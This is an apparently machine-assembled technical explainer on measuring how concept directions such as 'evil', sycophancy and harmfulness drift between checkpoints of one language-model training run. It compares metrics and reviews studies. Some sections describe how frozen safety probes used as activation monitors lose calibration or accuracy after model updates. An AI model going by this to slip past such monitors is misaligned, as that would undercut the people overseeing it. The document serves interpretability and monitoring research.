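# Measuring drift of concept directions between checkpoints of a single training run

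## What is a concept direction, and what can change between two checkpoints?

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that represents a concept such as harmfulness, sycophancy or truth. When text involves the concept, the model's activations tend to lie further along that vector than they do for other text. Researchers use these vectors to monitor models, and also to steer their behaviour by adding the vector to the activations. But training keeps changing the model's weights, so a vector computed early in a training run may not fit the final model. Drift is the change in a concept direction between two points in the run. The amount of drift measured depends a lot on the metric, because a model's activations can change in several quite different ways, and most of them can be mistaken for a change in the vector.

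Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of these models, keeps one vector of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes in a linear projection of the stream, computes on it and adds the result back. So at any layer, the stream is the token's original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. The vector has d entries, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

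A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one step of training. Most developers keep their checkpoints private, but a few open projects publish them. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints for each model size. Anyone can run the same sentence through the step 3,000 and step 143,000 checkpoints of one Pythia model and compare the two residual streams.

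### Two ways to get a direction

The simpler method is the difference in means. Take "evil", which Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed through 17 pretraining checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. They had the model continue stories about a character called Alex, who in one version means harm and in the other is harmless. (What would Alex do with a neighbour's lost wallet?) A second model scored each continuation for evilness and for coherence, and the researchers threw out the ones that failed on either count. They then averaged the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of the surviving texts, separately for the evil and the harmless ones, and subtracted:

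v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation on examples with the concept and μ⁻ the mean on examples without it.

The other method is to keep the model fixed and train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The probe scores an activation x as w·x + b, and training picks w and b so that the score separates the positive examples from the negative ones. The weight vector w can then serve as the concept direction.

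One might expect the two methods to agree, and often they roughly do, but Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why they need not. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and some unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. The unrelated feature then leaks into any score taken along the truth direction. A classifier does better if it tilts away from the leak, so the probe ends up pointing somewhere other than the truth direction. For one standard kind of probe (linear discriminant analysis) the tilt has an exact form:

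w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-in-means probes classify about as well as other probes, and that their directions have more causal influence on the model's output. For measuring drift, the Σ matters in another way too. A probe's weights depend on how everything else in the data varies, so they can move between checkpoints even when both class means stay exactly where they were.

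### Notation

We label n inputs as having the concept or not, run them through checkpoints s and t of the same model, and record the residual stream at the same layer and token position each time. This gives two n × d activation matrices, X_s and X_t, in which row i comes from the same input. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) use the same setup for the general problem of comparing networks. The concept directions at the two checkpoints are v_s and v_t.

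To write the difference in means in this notation, let c be a column of n numbers, with 1/n⁺ for each of the n⁺ positive examples and −1/n⁻ for each of the n⁻ negative ones. Then v_s = X_sᵀc and v_t = X_tᵀc. Since the entries of c sum to zero, any vector that training adds equally to every activation has no effect on v_t.

### Five kinds of change

Suppose the whole activation space rotates between checkpoints s and t, so that X_t = X_s R for some rotation R. Then v_t = Rᵀv_s, and every other concept direction rotates in the same way. The angles between concepts and the distances between inputs stay the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. So two checkpoints could in principle behave identically and still have "evil" directions at right angles to each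 other. Real training is somewhat more constrained. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that individual coordinates have special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm.

Rotation seems to account for a lot of the movement in at least one small model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using explained variance, the share of activation variance that a reconstruction accounts for. With no alignment, explained variance across the two checkpoints was −0.86, much worse than always predicting the mean. After a single fitted rotation it was +0.73, which leaves a fair amount that the rotation did not capture.

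*One concept can move relative to the others.* For example, "evil" might move toward "impolite" while everything else stays put. A rotation of the whole space can't cause this, because rotations preserve angles. This is probably what most people mean when they ask whether a concept has changed. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of their four persona vectors across checkpoints, "evil" and "impolite" moved in parallel while "sycophantic" stayed near its starting point.

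Tracking each concept separately is not enough to detect this kind of change, though. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracks the directions of individual concepts over 200 steps of reinforcement learning. At one late layer, every plotted concept ended up at a cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of 0.018 to 0.033 from its starting direction, or roughly 11 to 15 degrees. Angles this similar could arise if all the concepts had rotated together, or if each had moved slightly in its own direction.

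*Rescaling.* If every activation grows by the same factor, v_t is longer than v_s but points the same way. The difference in length matters for steering, which adds the vector to the model's activations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the scale of the residual stream varies substantially over pretraining, so they set the strength of each steering vector as a fraction of the typical activation norm.

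Uneven rescaling is worse because it changes directions. Suppose a space has two coordinates with equal spread, and the difference in means and the probe weights are both (1, 1) at checkpoint s. If training then triples the first coordinate, the difference in means becomes (3, 1), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the original. To keep the probe's output the same, its weights must become (1/3, 1), which also has a cosine of 0.89 with the original but is rotated the opposite way. The two estimates were identical at checkpoint s and now have a cosine of only 0.6 with each other, even though no information about any input was lost.

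Training may shift the mean activation by adding the same vector b to every activation. The difference in means stays the same because b cancels, but every score from a probe fitted at checkpoint s and left unchanged moves by w·b. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a threshold so that a harmfulness probe would flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in an updated version of the model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one, changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18. The ranking of prompts was mostly intact, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Shire and Kim needed both the shift and a change in the spread of the scores to account for their results.

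The estimate of a direction can change even when the direction itself does not. Both v_s and v_t come from a finite set of examples, and a different set would have given somewhat different vectors. The problem gets worse when the examples change between checkpoints. In the "evil" experiment, each checkpoint wrote its own stories, so the rows of X_s and X_t do not match. Sadism also became more common in the stories early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's evil persona was being refined, which may well be right. But some of the vector's movement could also come from averaging over different texts, and measuring how much would require running the same texts through every checkpoint.

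### What each metric ignores

A metric is invariant to a kind of change if that change never affects its score. Klabunde and colleagues formally define a metric m as invariant to a group of transformations if m(X_s, X_t) = m(φ(X_s), φ′(X_t)) for every φ and φ′ in the group. Invariance is useful when the change is irrelevant to the question, but it makes the metric miss changes that are relevant.

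The simplest metric is the raw cosine, the cosine of the angle between v_s and v_t. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection that best maps X_s onto X_t, and affine alignment does the same with any linear map plus an offset. The aligned cosine is the cosine between v_t and v_s after either alignment carries v_s over to checkpoint t. The remaining metrics compare the full activation matrices. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of axes, one at each checkpoint, along which the activations correlate best, and SVCCA does this after discarding the minor components. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among the inputs' activations at one checkpoint with the pattern at the other.

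| Metric | Common rotation | Uniform scaling | Uneven scaling or shear | Shifted mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw cosine | counts | ignored | counts | ignored, if v is a difference in means |
| Procrustes distance | ignored | counts | counts | ignored only after centering |
| Aligned cosine after Procrustes | ignored | ignored | counts | ignored only after centering |
| CKA | ignored | ignored | counts | ignored |
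| SVCCA | ignored | ignored | ignored only if the same subspace survives | ignored |
| CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Affine alignment | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |

The entry for affine alignment needs a qualification. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that the fit of a linear regression stays the same under linear maps of the activations it predicts from, but can change when the activations it predicts are stretched.

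Kornblith and colleagues want a metric to ignore rotation and uniform scaling, but not every invertible linear map. The argument for ignoring all such maps, which they credit to earlier work by Raghu and others, is that the next layer of a network can undo them, so they need not change what the network does. One reason they give for disagreeing is that training is sensitive to scale, since gradient descent learns first along the directions with the most variance. They also prove that once there are at least as many dimensions as examples, a metric that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to any two matrices of full rank. This is normal for language models. With 400 examples and 1,024 dimensions, for example, there is usually a linear map that carries X_s onto X_t exactly, whatever training did in between.

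A shear is an invertible linear map, and it can move the "evil" direction toward the "impolite" direction without moving the other concept directions. So a metric that is unaffected by every invertible linear map will miss much of what people would call concept drift.

### Why the answer depends on the use

A frozen probe is fitted at one checkpoint, s, and reused at later ones, whereas a refitted probe is trained afresh at each checkpoint. A common rotation R harms a frozen harmfulness probe because the probe keeps the weights w_s when it now needs Rᵀw_s. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps of training. An affine map, fitted on paired activations from the two checkpoints without labels, restored their performance in all nine cases, so the activations still held the information, but the old probes no longer matched how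 it was encoded. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen safety probes after fine-tuning. Between 43% and 54% of them, depending on the fine-tuning method, lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, and retraining recovered most of the loss. For a frozen probe, then, raw cosine is a more suitable metric than any that aligns the checkpoints first, though it misses a shift in the mean.

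Drift can also mean a change in how concepts relate to one another, such as whether "evil" is still close to "impolite" and far from "humorous". Rotating all the directions together preserves these relationships, so a metric that counts a common rotation will report drift even when they haven't changed. A refitted probe doesn't answer the question either. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using the contrast between reasoning problems and factual questions as the concept. The directions before and after had an average cosine of about 0.45, while a refitted probe separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But a classifier that saw only which words the prompts contained reached 0.99 on the same task, so the probe's perfect separation is little evidence of where the concept sits among others.

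A rotation can take any vector exactly onto any other vector of the same length, so a concept's directions at the two checkpoints, v_s and v_t, cannot by themselves show whether the concept moved on its own or the whole space rotated with it. Telling these apart requires either the directions of other concepts or the full matrices X_s and X_t.

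## Why can raw cosine similarity compare checkpoints of the same run?

The raw cosine between v_s and v_t is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by both vectors' lengths. It is meaningful only if each coordinate of the residual stream plays roughly the same role at both checkpoints. There is reason to expect this within a single run, because the later weights are the earlier weights plus a long series of small updates, but not between models with different random starting weights. Little is known theoretically about how far the roles can shift over a whole run.

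### Separately trained models

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a method for shrinking language models, prove an exact version of the rotation symmetry. Take a trained model and any rotation R. Multiply the embedding matrix by R, so that every token's vector starts out rotated. Replace each matrix W_in that reads from the residual stream with RᵀW_in, which undoes the rotation before the layer computes anything:

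(XR)(RᵀW_in) = XW_in

We then replace each matrix W_out that writes to the stream with W_out R, so that the layer's contribution is rotated too. The final output matrix also undoes the rotation. The new model gives the same output as the old one on every input, but its "evil" direction is Rᵀv instead of v. The rotation has to be the same everywhere, as *ARO* (2026) points out, because all the layers add to one stream.

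Normalization complicates this a little. Before each layer, a transformer rescales the stream to a standard length. A rotation doesn't affect this rescaling, but the transformer usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different gains. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore fold the gains into the next W_in before rotating. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries, and they fold that subtraction into the preceding W_out. Neither step changes what the network computes.

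Training from scratch is a bit like picking R at random. Developers typically draw the starting weights from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as a Gaussian, so any set of weights is as likely as its rotated copy. If training works the same way from both starting points, the finished model's "evil" direction is equally likely to point anywhere. Its cosine with the "evil" direction of a second, separately trained model will then be close to zero, even if both models have learned the same thing. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers with different random starts. The average correlation between same-numbered features was 0.005, and aligning the models raised it to 0.902.

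A single run draws its starting weights only once. A coordinate such as 17 has nearly the same role at step 3,001 as it had at step 3,000.

### How far can one step move an activation?

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) state this intuition as a theorem in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. They train sparse autoencoders on successive checkpoints to break activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. Because of this theorem, they start each autoencoder from the one trained on the previous checkpoint.

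It makes two assumptions. The length of the gradient never exceeds some number G, and changing the weights by a small amount changes the activation by at most L times that amount. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by at most ηG. So for a given token in a given text,

‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖ ≤ ηLG

where t − 1 and t are consecutive training steps. To keep the change below a chosen ε, it is enough to set η below ε/(LG).

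By the same bound, each class mean moves by at most ηLG, so the difference in means, v, moves by at most 2ηLG. This could still turn v noticeably, because v may be much shorter than the activations. Suppose ηLG is 0.1% of the typical activation norm and v is a tenth as long as a typical activation. Then one step can move v by up to 2% of its length, turning it by about one degree at most.

Over many steps, the theorem's bound becomes too loose to be useful. The theorem doesn't restrict the direction of each move, so the bound for T steps is TηLG. At 0.1% of the activation's length per step, the bound allows an activation to reverse completely after 2,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps it is 100 times the activation's length. The actual movement over those 100,000 steps could be much smaller. Moves in independent random directions would add up to about √100,000 × 0.1%, or 32% of the activation's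 length, and moves that mostly cancelled could add up to almost zero.

The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but Adam moves each weight by up to roughly η per step even when its gradient is tiny. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that Xu and colleagues mainly studied, a single step could therefore be about 20,000η long, however small G is. They acknowledge that real training may not meet the theorem's assumptions. In their measurements, many feature directions kept turning after the features' meanings had settled.

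### How Adam breaks the symmetry

Rotating the whole network as described above leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along such a rotation. A small step of plain gradient descent therefore does not push the network toward a rotated copy of itself, although activations can still rotate as a by-product of learning.

Adam, by contrast, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this makes every weight with a nonzero gradient move by about the same amount. So if the gradient is (3, 1), Adam moves along (1, 1), which is 27 degrees away from it. If the axes are rotated so that the first one points along the gradient, the same gradient becomes (√10, 0), and Adam moves exactly along it. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though the loss does not.

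Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this on pairs of small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. Both copies in a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had rotated query and key matrices (which determine how strongly an attention head weights each token). With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the copies stayed together up to rounding error. With Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end of training their products of the query and key matrices differed by 56%.

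That symmetry is inside attention heads, but Elhage and colleagues studied the residual stream itself, in a 200-million-parameter model. If no axis is special, the entries of an activation vector should look normally distributed, with a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. The kurtosis they measured was far higher. Changing LayerNorm to remove its dependence on the axes did not lower it, and their tests made rounding error an unlikely cause. But when they inserted a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers throughout training, the stream's kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, and the model performed about as well as without the rotation.

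This left Adam as the most likely cause, which Caples and Neuhaus tested in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The contrast is very clear, although it comes from only one small model.

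Using Adam does not make separately trained models comparable. Singh notes that Adam still treats two models alike if they differ only in the order or signs of their coordinates. A fresh run is therefore equally likely to produce a concept direction v or its opposite −v, so the expected cosine between the concept's directions in two separate runs is still zero.

Adam could make raw cosine either more or less reliable within a run. Features that line up with particular coordinates may tend to stay there, which would keep the coordinates comparable. But Adam's rescaled steps, unlike the gradient itself, can also have a component along a rotation of the whole network. One of Singh's experiments gives some indirect evidence that a common start helps. Averaging the weights of two models, entry by entry, only works well if the entries play matching roles. For Adam-trained pairs that differed by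 a rotation from the beginning, averaging raised the loss by 0.052 nats, even after Procrustes alignment. Averaging copies that had shared a short initial stretch of training didn't raise the loss. Still, these copies had trained for equally long, so the experiment doesn't show how well an early checkpoint matches a late one. That match can become poor within one run, as it did for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, where explained variance without alignment was negative.

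Results from Adam-trained checkpoints also may not carry over to newer runs that use Muon, an optimizer that rescales whole matrices instead of single weights. Muon passes Singh's test for respecting rotations, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that a variant of it trained the large Chinese model Kimi K2. Some preference for the axes could remain, because developers typically keep Adam for the embeddings.

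### What cosine would unrelated directions have?

Pick a fixed direction and a random unit vector in d dimensions. Choose the axes so that the fixed direction is the first one. The cosine is then the random vector's first entry. The squares of all d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation

σ = 1/√d

With d = 4,096, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between two random directions is about 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the exact distribution and finds that over 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero.

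By this standard, a cosine of 0.3 is very large. At d = 4,096, it is 19 standard deviations above zero. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found roughly this value between their earliest and final persona vectors. But a cosine of 0.3 is also an angle of about 73 degrees, with only 9% of the squared length of one vector lying along the other. It is therefore strong evidence that two directions are related, but not that they are nearly the same.

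The 1/√d baseline assumes that unrelated directions spread evenly over all d dimensions, which directions computed from real activations generally don't. If most of the variance lies in a few dimensions, a difference in means will tend to lie there too, and two unrelated ones will overlap more. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the activations along their principal components. For independent random vectors with this covariance, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly 1/√k, where

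k = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

This k is the participation ratio, which *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) uses as a measure of effective dimensionality. If n components share the variance equally and the others have none, k equals n. With k = 20, the standard deviation is about 0.22, so a cosine of 0.3 is not unusual. A few outsized coordinates can cause this. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small number of them dominate the cosine similarity between any two tokens.

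Luo, Liang and Xuan (*SteerCheck*, 2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They computed a sycophancy-related direction in Qwen3-14B from 128 pairs of contrasting examples, then compared it with three kinds of random direction, with 320 of each.

| How the random directions were made | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any direction in the full space | 0.014 | 0% |
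| Any direction within the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| Same example pairs, with the labels in each pair swapped at random | 0.58 | 25.3% |

Swapping labels looks like the most careful baseline, since it keeps the texts and the method the same. But the directions it produces still contain a lot of the original concept. Each pair's difference dᵢ has some component along the overall direction u (scaled to length 1), and random signs rarely cancel these components completely. The standard deviation of the resulting cosine is approximately

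A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. Here A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Adding more pairs doesn't fix the problem. It shrinks the leftover part along u, but it shrinks the rest of the vector at the same rate, and the cosine depends only on their ratio.

For drift, it is therefore safer to build the baseline from texts unrelated to the concept. To test whether the "evil" directions at two checkpoints are related at all, one can split neutral texts into two random groups, using a different split at each checkpoint, and take the cosine between the two differences in means. Repeating this n times gives a range of cosines expected by chance. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026), which compares emotion directions between languages, computes a p-value from shuffled cosines like these. The p-value is (1 + the number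 of shuffled cosines at least as high as the real cosine) / (n + 1).

Using the *same* random split at both checkpoints shows how far the direction for an arbitrary contrast moves during training. Suppose "evil" has a cosine of 0.6 between two checkpoints. If arbitrary contrasts also have cosines around 0.6, "evil" has moved a typical amount, but if theirs are around 0.9, it has moved unusually far. Directions for unrelated concepts, such as past versus present tense, can also serve as this baseline and are probably more realistic than random splits.

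### Small turns can add up to a large drift

Small turns between neighbouring checkpoints can add up to a large one over a run. For example, if every neighbouring pair of "evil" directions across 17 checkpoints has a cosine of 0.95, the direction turns by about 18 degrees at each of the 16 steps. If each turn is towards a new direction at right angles to all the earlier vectors, the cosine with the first checkpoint shrinks by a factor of 0.95 each time. The first and last directions then have a cosine of 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44, an angle of 64 degrees.

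The drift can be much faster if every turn goes the same way in a single plane. The direction is then at right angles to its starting point after five steps and almost exactly reversed after ten. By step 16 it has turned 291 degrees, and its cosine with the starting direction has risen back to 0.36. The direction could also swing back and forth and finish where it began, or it could never move at all. If the true direction is constant but each estimate contains independent error, every pair can have a cosine of 0.95, however far apart the checkpoints are. The cosines between neighbouring checkpoints are the same in all four cases.

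The spacing between checkpoints also affects what a cosine shows about drift. A cosine of 0.95 is an 18-degree turn whether the checkpoints are a billion or a trillion tokens apart, but the rate of turning differs by a factor of a thousand. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose checkpoints close together early in training and further apart later, and found that the largest movements between neighbouring checkpoints came early. The uneven spacing can't have produced this slowdown, and if anything makes it look smaller than it was, because longer gaps leave more room for movement. The learning rate is a more plausible confounder. It usually falls during a run, so directions may settle partly because the steps get smaller.

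The choice of reference checkpoint can make the same data look like convergence or decay. In the earlier example with fresh turns, the direction turns at the same rate throughout, yet its cosine with the final checkpoint's direction rises from 0.44 to 1, while its cosine with the first checkpoint's direction falls from 1 to 0.44. Similarity to the final checkpoint always ends at 1, so its rise is weak evidence of stabilization unless the turn per token also shrinks.

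Total drift also depends on which checkpoint it is measured from. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their analysis on another open model, Apertus-8B, the persona vectors moved less than they had in OLMo-3. They suggest this is probably because the first available Apertus checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining, compared with about 0.2% for the earliest usable one in OLMo-3. Their method can't start at the very beginning of training because it needs a model that can already write coherent text. Publishing the cosine between every pair of checkpoints, along with each checkpoint's token count, would let readers choose their own reference checkpoint and compare drift over matching stretches of training.

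## What have raw cosines shown on real training runs?

Persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B rotated substantially during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed the vectors as differences in means at 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, using layer 20 for "humorous" and layer 16 for "evil", "impolite" and "sycophantic". At the earliest usable checkpoint, after about 13 billion tokens (0.22% of pretraining), the vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. The cosine then rose steadily over the run.

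Neighbouring checkpoints had much more similar vectors throughout training, especially late in the run. Part of the agreement at the very end is due to the last three checkpoints being close together, at 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 trillion tokens, while the gap just before them is 2.9 trillion tokens.

A 73-degree turn is easier to judge when compared with how much the vector changes while the model stays the same. At the final checkpoint, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also computed the "evil" vector from two other prompt formats, one with short dialogues and one with stories. The three "evil" vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, so changing the format alone turned the vector by more than 60 degrees. Changing the model that scored the texts had much less effect, with cosines of at least 0.93.

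The drift over nearly all of pretraining is not much larger than the difference between the "evil" directions that two reasonable methods produce at one checkpoint. The prompt format was the same at every checkpoint, so it can't explain the drift directly, but differences between the texts that each checkpoint wrote could have a similar effect.

### Early vectors still steer the finished model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added vectors from early checkpoints to the activations of the finished Instruct model, the version trained to follow instructions. The early vectors still made its answers more evil or sycophantic, and vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. The researchers conclude that the same direction persists through training.

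This could be consistent with a cosine of 0.3, because a vector with that cosine still has 30% of its length along the final direction. For "evil", the added vector was 0.55 times as long as a typical activation, so an early vector would still push the activation along the final pretraining direction by about 0.17 of a typical activation's length. That may be enough to change the model's answers, even if the rest of the vector does nothing.

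It is also possible that many different directions produce evil text. There is some evidence for this on dialogue prompts, where the vector from stories raised the evilness score by 25.5 points out of 100 and the vector from dialogues raised it by 18.8, even though the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart. Not every direction works, since in a separate test at five checkpoints the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of random vectors or vectors from shuffled labels. Still, if two vectors this far apart can both steer toward "evil", successful steering is weak evidence that an early vector and a late one are the same direction.

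### Why Apertus seems to drift less

The persona vectors drifted less in Apertus-8B than in OLMo-3, but the first public Apertus checkpoint comes after 210 billion of its 15 trillion training tokens, or 1.4% of the run. In OLMo-3, six of the usable checkpoints come before the 1.4% mark, at about 84 billion tokens, and they cover the period when its vectors were turning fastest. The Apertus vectors may have turned just as fast at the same stage, but no public checkpoints cover it.

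A fairer comparison would start OLMo-3 at its 84-billion-token checkpoint, which matches Apertus by fraction of the run, or at its 210-billion-token checkpoint, which matches it by amount of text. If the OLMo-3 vectors then drift about as much as the Apertus ones, Apertus's late start explains the whole difference. If they still drift more, something else about the two models must matter, such as training data or learning rates.

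Less drift did not mean better steering. "Evil" vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through pretraining, had almost no effect on the Apertus Instruct model, possibly because Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered it more gently, with a vector 0.3 times the typical activation length instead of 0.55.

### Harmfulness directions turn together

In a second study of OLMo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace kept the texts fixed and used many more checkpoints, 39 in all, from the untrained model to the final Instruct version. Their harmful prompts came from seven categories of the BeaverTails dataset: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. With 1,000 prompts per category, they computed the difference in means between harmful prompts and ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. They used layer 15 throughout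 because it separated harmful from harmless prompts best in the Instruct model.

This exploratory post on the forum LessWrong exists in two versions. The version by Maruyama and Pace appears to be the earlier one and carries an automated rejection notice citing a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. The other version has no such notice. The rule concerns the writing, not the measurements, and the code and directions are public, but the results deserve less weight than those of the persona-vector study.

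Maruyama and Pace computed the cosine between the harmfulness directions at every pair of checkpoints. Checkpoints close together in training always had more similar directions than checkpoints further apart. This rules out two possibilities that cosines between neighbouring checkpoints leave open. If the true direction were constant and each estimate had independent error, distant pairs would be as similar as close ones. If the direction swung back and forth, some distant pairs would be more similar than closer ones.

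The cosine matrix has three blocks, roughly early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. The cosine falls slowly with the distance between checkpoints inside a block and drops sharply from one block to another. Uneven spacing between checkpoints can create such blocks, but Maruyama and Pace point out that some of the boundaries fall where the checkpoints are evenly spaced.

The largest single shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage that trains the model on example answers. The number of training steps between these two checkpoints is unknown, so the direction could have turned quickly or turned slowly over many steps.

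### The categories keep their relations

All seven categories had nearly the same matrix. The relations between categories settled very early. Each category's cosine with a general harmfulness direction changed sharply over about the first 1,000 steps, then stayed roughly level for the rest of pretraining. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general direction, and privacy stayed the furthest away. At about 4.2 million tokens per step, the first 1,000 steps cover about 4 billion tokens, so the cosines levelled off before any persona vector was measurable.

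The directions therefore kept turning while the angles between them stayed about the same. A rotation of the whole activation space would produce this pattern. Maruyama and Pace suggest that global changes in the model cause most of the movement, but they leave open whether a single rotation could account for it.

There is a more local explanation, however. All seven directions subtract the mean of harmless prompts from the same dataset, and all seven harmful sets come from another single dataset. The directions therefore share a large component, which includes any difference in style between the two datasets. Write each category's direction as

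v_k = s + u_k

where s is the shared part and u_k is the part specific to category k. Suppose s makes up 80% of the squared length and the specific parts are at right angles to s and to each other. Any two categories then have a cosine of 0.8. Now let s turn by 60 degrees, staying at right angles to every u_k, while the specific parts stay where they are. Each category's cosine with its own earlier direction falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, but the cosines between categories are still 0.8. The seven matrices would look the same and the relations would hold, even if no other concept in the model had moved.

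Running the same analysis on a concept from unrelated texts could help distinguish this from a common rotation. Maruyama and Pace computed a truthfulness direction, but used it to compare classification accuracy, not drift. They also found that the mean activation of the harmless prompts jumped at the same checkpoints as that of the harmful prompts. This supports the idea of a global change, although an identical jump in both means would cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

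The general harmfulness direction is close to an average of the seven category directions. Even if those seven were equally long and at right angles to each other, each would have a cosine of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with their average. The baseline for a category's similarity to general harmfulness is therefore about 0.38 rather than zero.

Supervised fine-tuning did change some of the relations, moving privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general direction. A rotation of the whole space preserves the angles between directions, so at least part of this shift was a change in the concepts relative to each other.

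The steering results seem to conflict with those for persona vectors, but the two studies don't show when a usable direction first appears. Harmfulness directions from the earliest checkpoints either made the Instruct model incoherent or failed to control it reliably, and became usable only from around step 100,000, or about 420 billion tokens. Persona vectors from well before that point already worked. However, Maruyama and Pace tried directions from only six checkpoints, so harmfulness directions could have become usable much earlier than step 100,000. They also measured how often the model refused requests, which is a different behaviour from writing evil text.

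### Features found without labels

Persona and harmfulness directions depend on someone choosing the concept and the examples. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a dictionary of features from the activations themselves. The autoencoder approximates each activation x as

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active, wᵢ is the feature's direction and b is a constant vector.

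For the main results of their method, SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues trained dictionaries on layer 4 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, at more than 50 of its 154 checkpoints. They then took the cosine between each feature's direction and its own direction at the end of training. For most features, the cosine was low or flat at first, then rose fast, then leveled off once the direction was close to its final one.

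The features' meanings changed in a similar order. Xu and colleagues determined each feature's meaning by reading the texts that activated it most. In the untrained model, the recognizable features responded to single tokens, such as the word "century", and the others looked like noise. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication in computer code, formed later. Their examples of this middle phase come from steps 5,000 to 11,000 of a 143,000-step run.

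Many directions kept turning after their features had settled into their final meanings. A vector saved for monitoring at that point could therefore become outdated even though the concept had not changed. Xu and colleagues show the movement only as plotted paths, so its size in degrees is unclear. They also rely on people reading example texts to judge when a meaning has settled, and those readers could easily miss a gradual change in what the feature responds to.

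Broadly the same pattern appeared at four deeper layers, in two other sizes of Pythia and in two versions of GPT-2. During one period early in training, almost all of the smaller GPT-2's activations pointed in nearly the same direction, and tracking became unreliable around that point.

### Does reusing the dictionary make features look stable?

SAE-Track initializes each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous checkpoint's. Without this, feature 200 at one checkpoint would not correspond to feature 200 at the next. Xu and colleagues note that even two dictionaries trained on the same activations can learn different features.

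Reusing the dictionary could make features look more stable than they are. The first dictionary was trained on 300 million tokens, and each later one on 15 million or fewer. If that is too little for a direction to adjust to the model's changes, the direction will stay too close to its previous position. Several dictionaries may also fit a checkpoint about equally well, and training will tend to find one near the starting point.

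The opposite error is also possible. A dictionary that has not fully converged will keep changing with more training, even if the model is frozen. This could explain some of the drift after a feature's meaning has settled.

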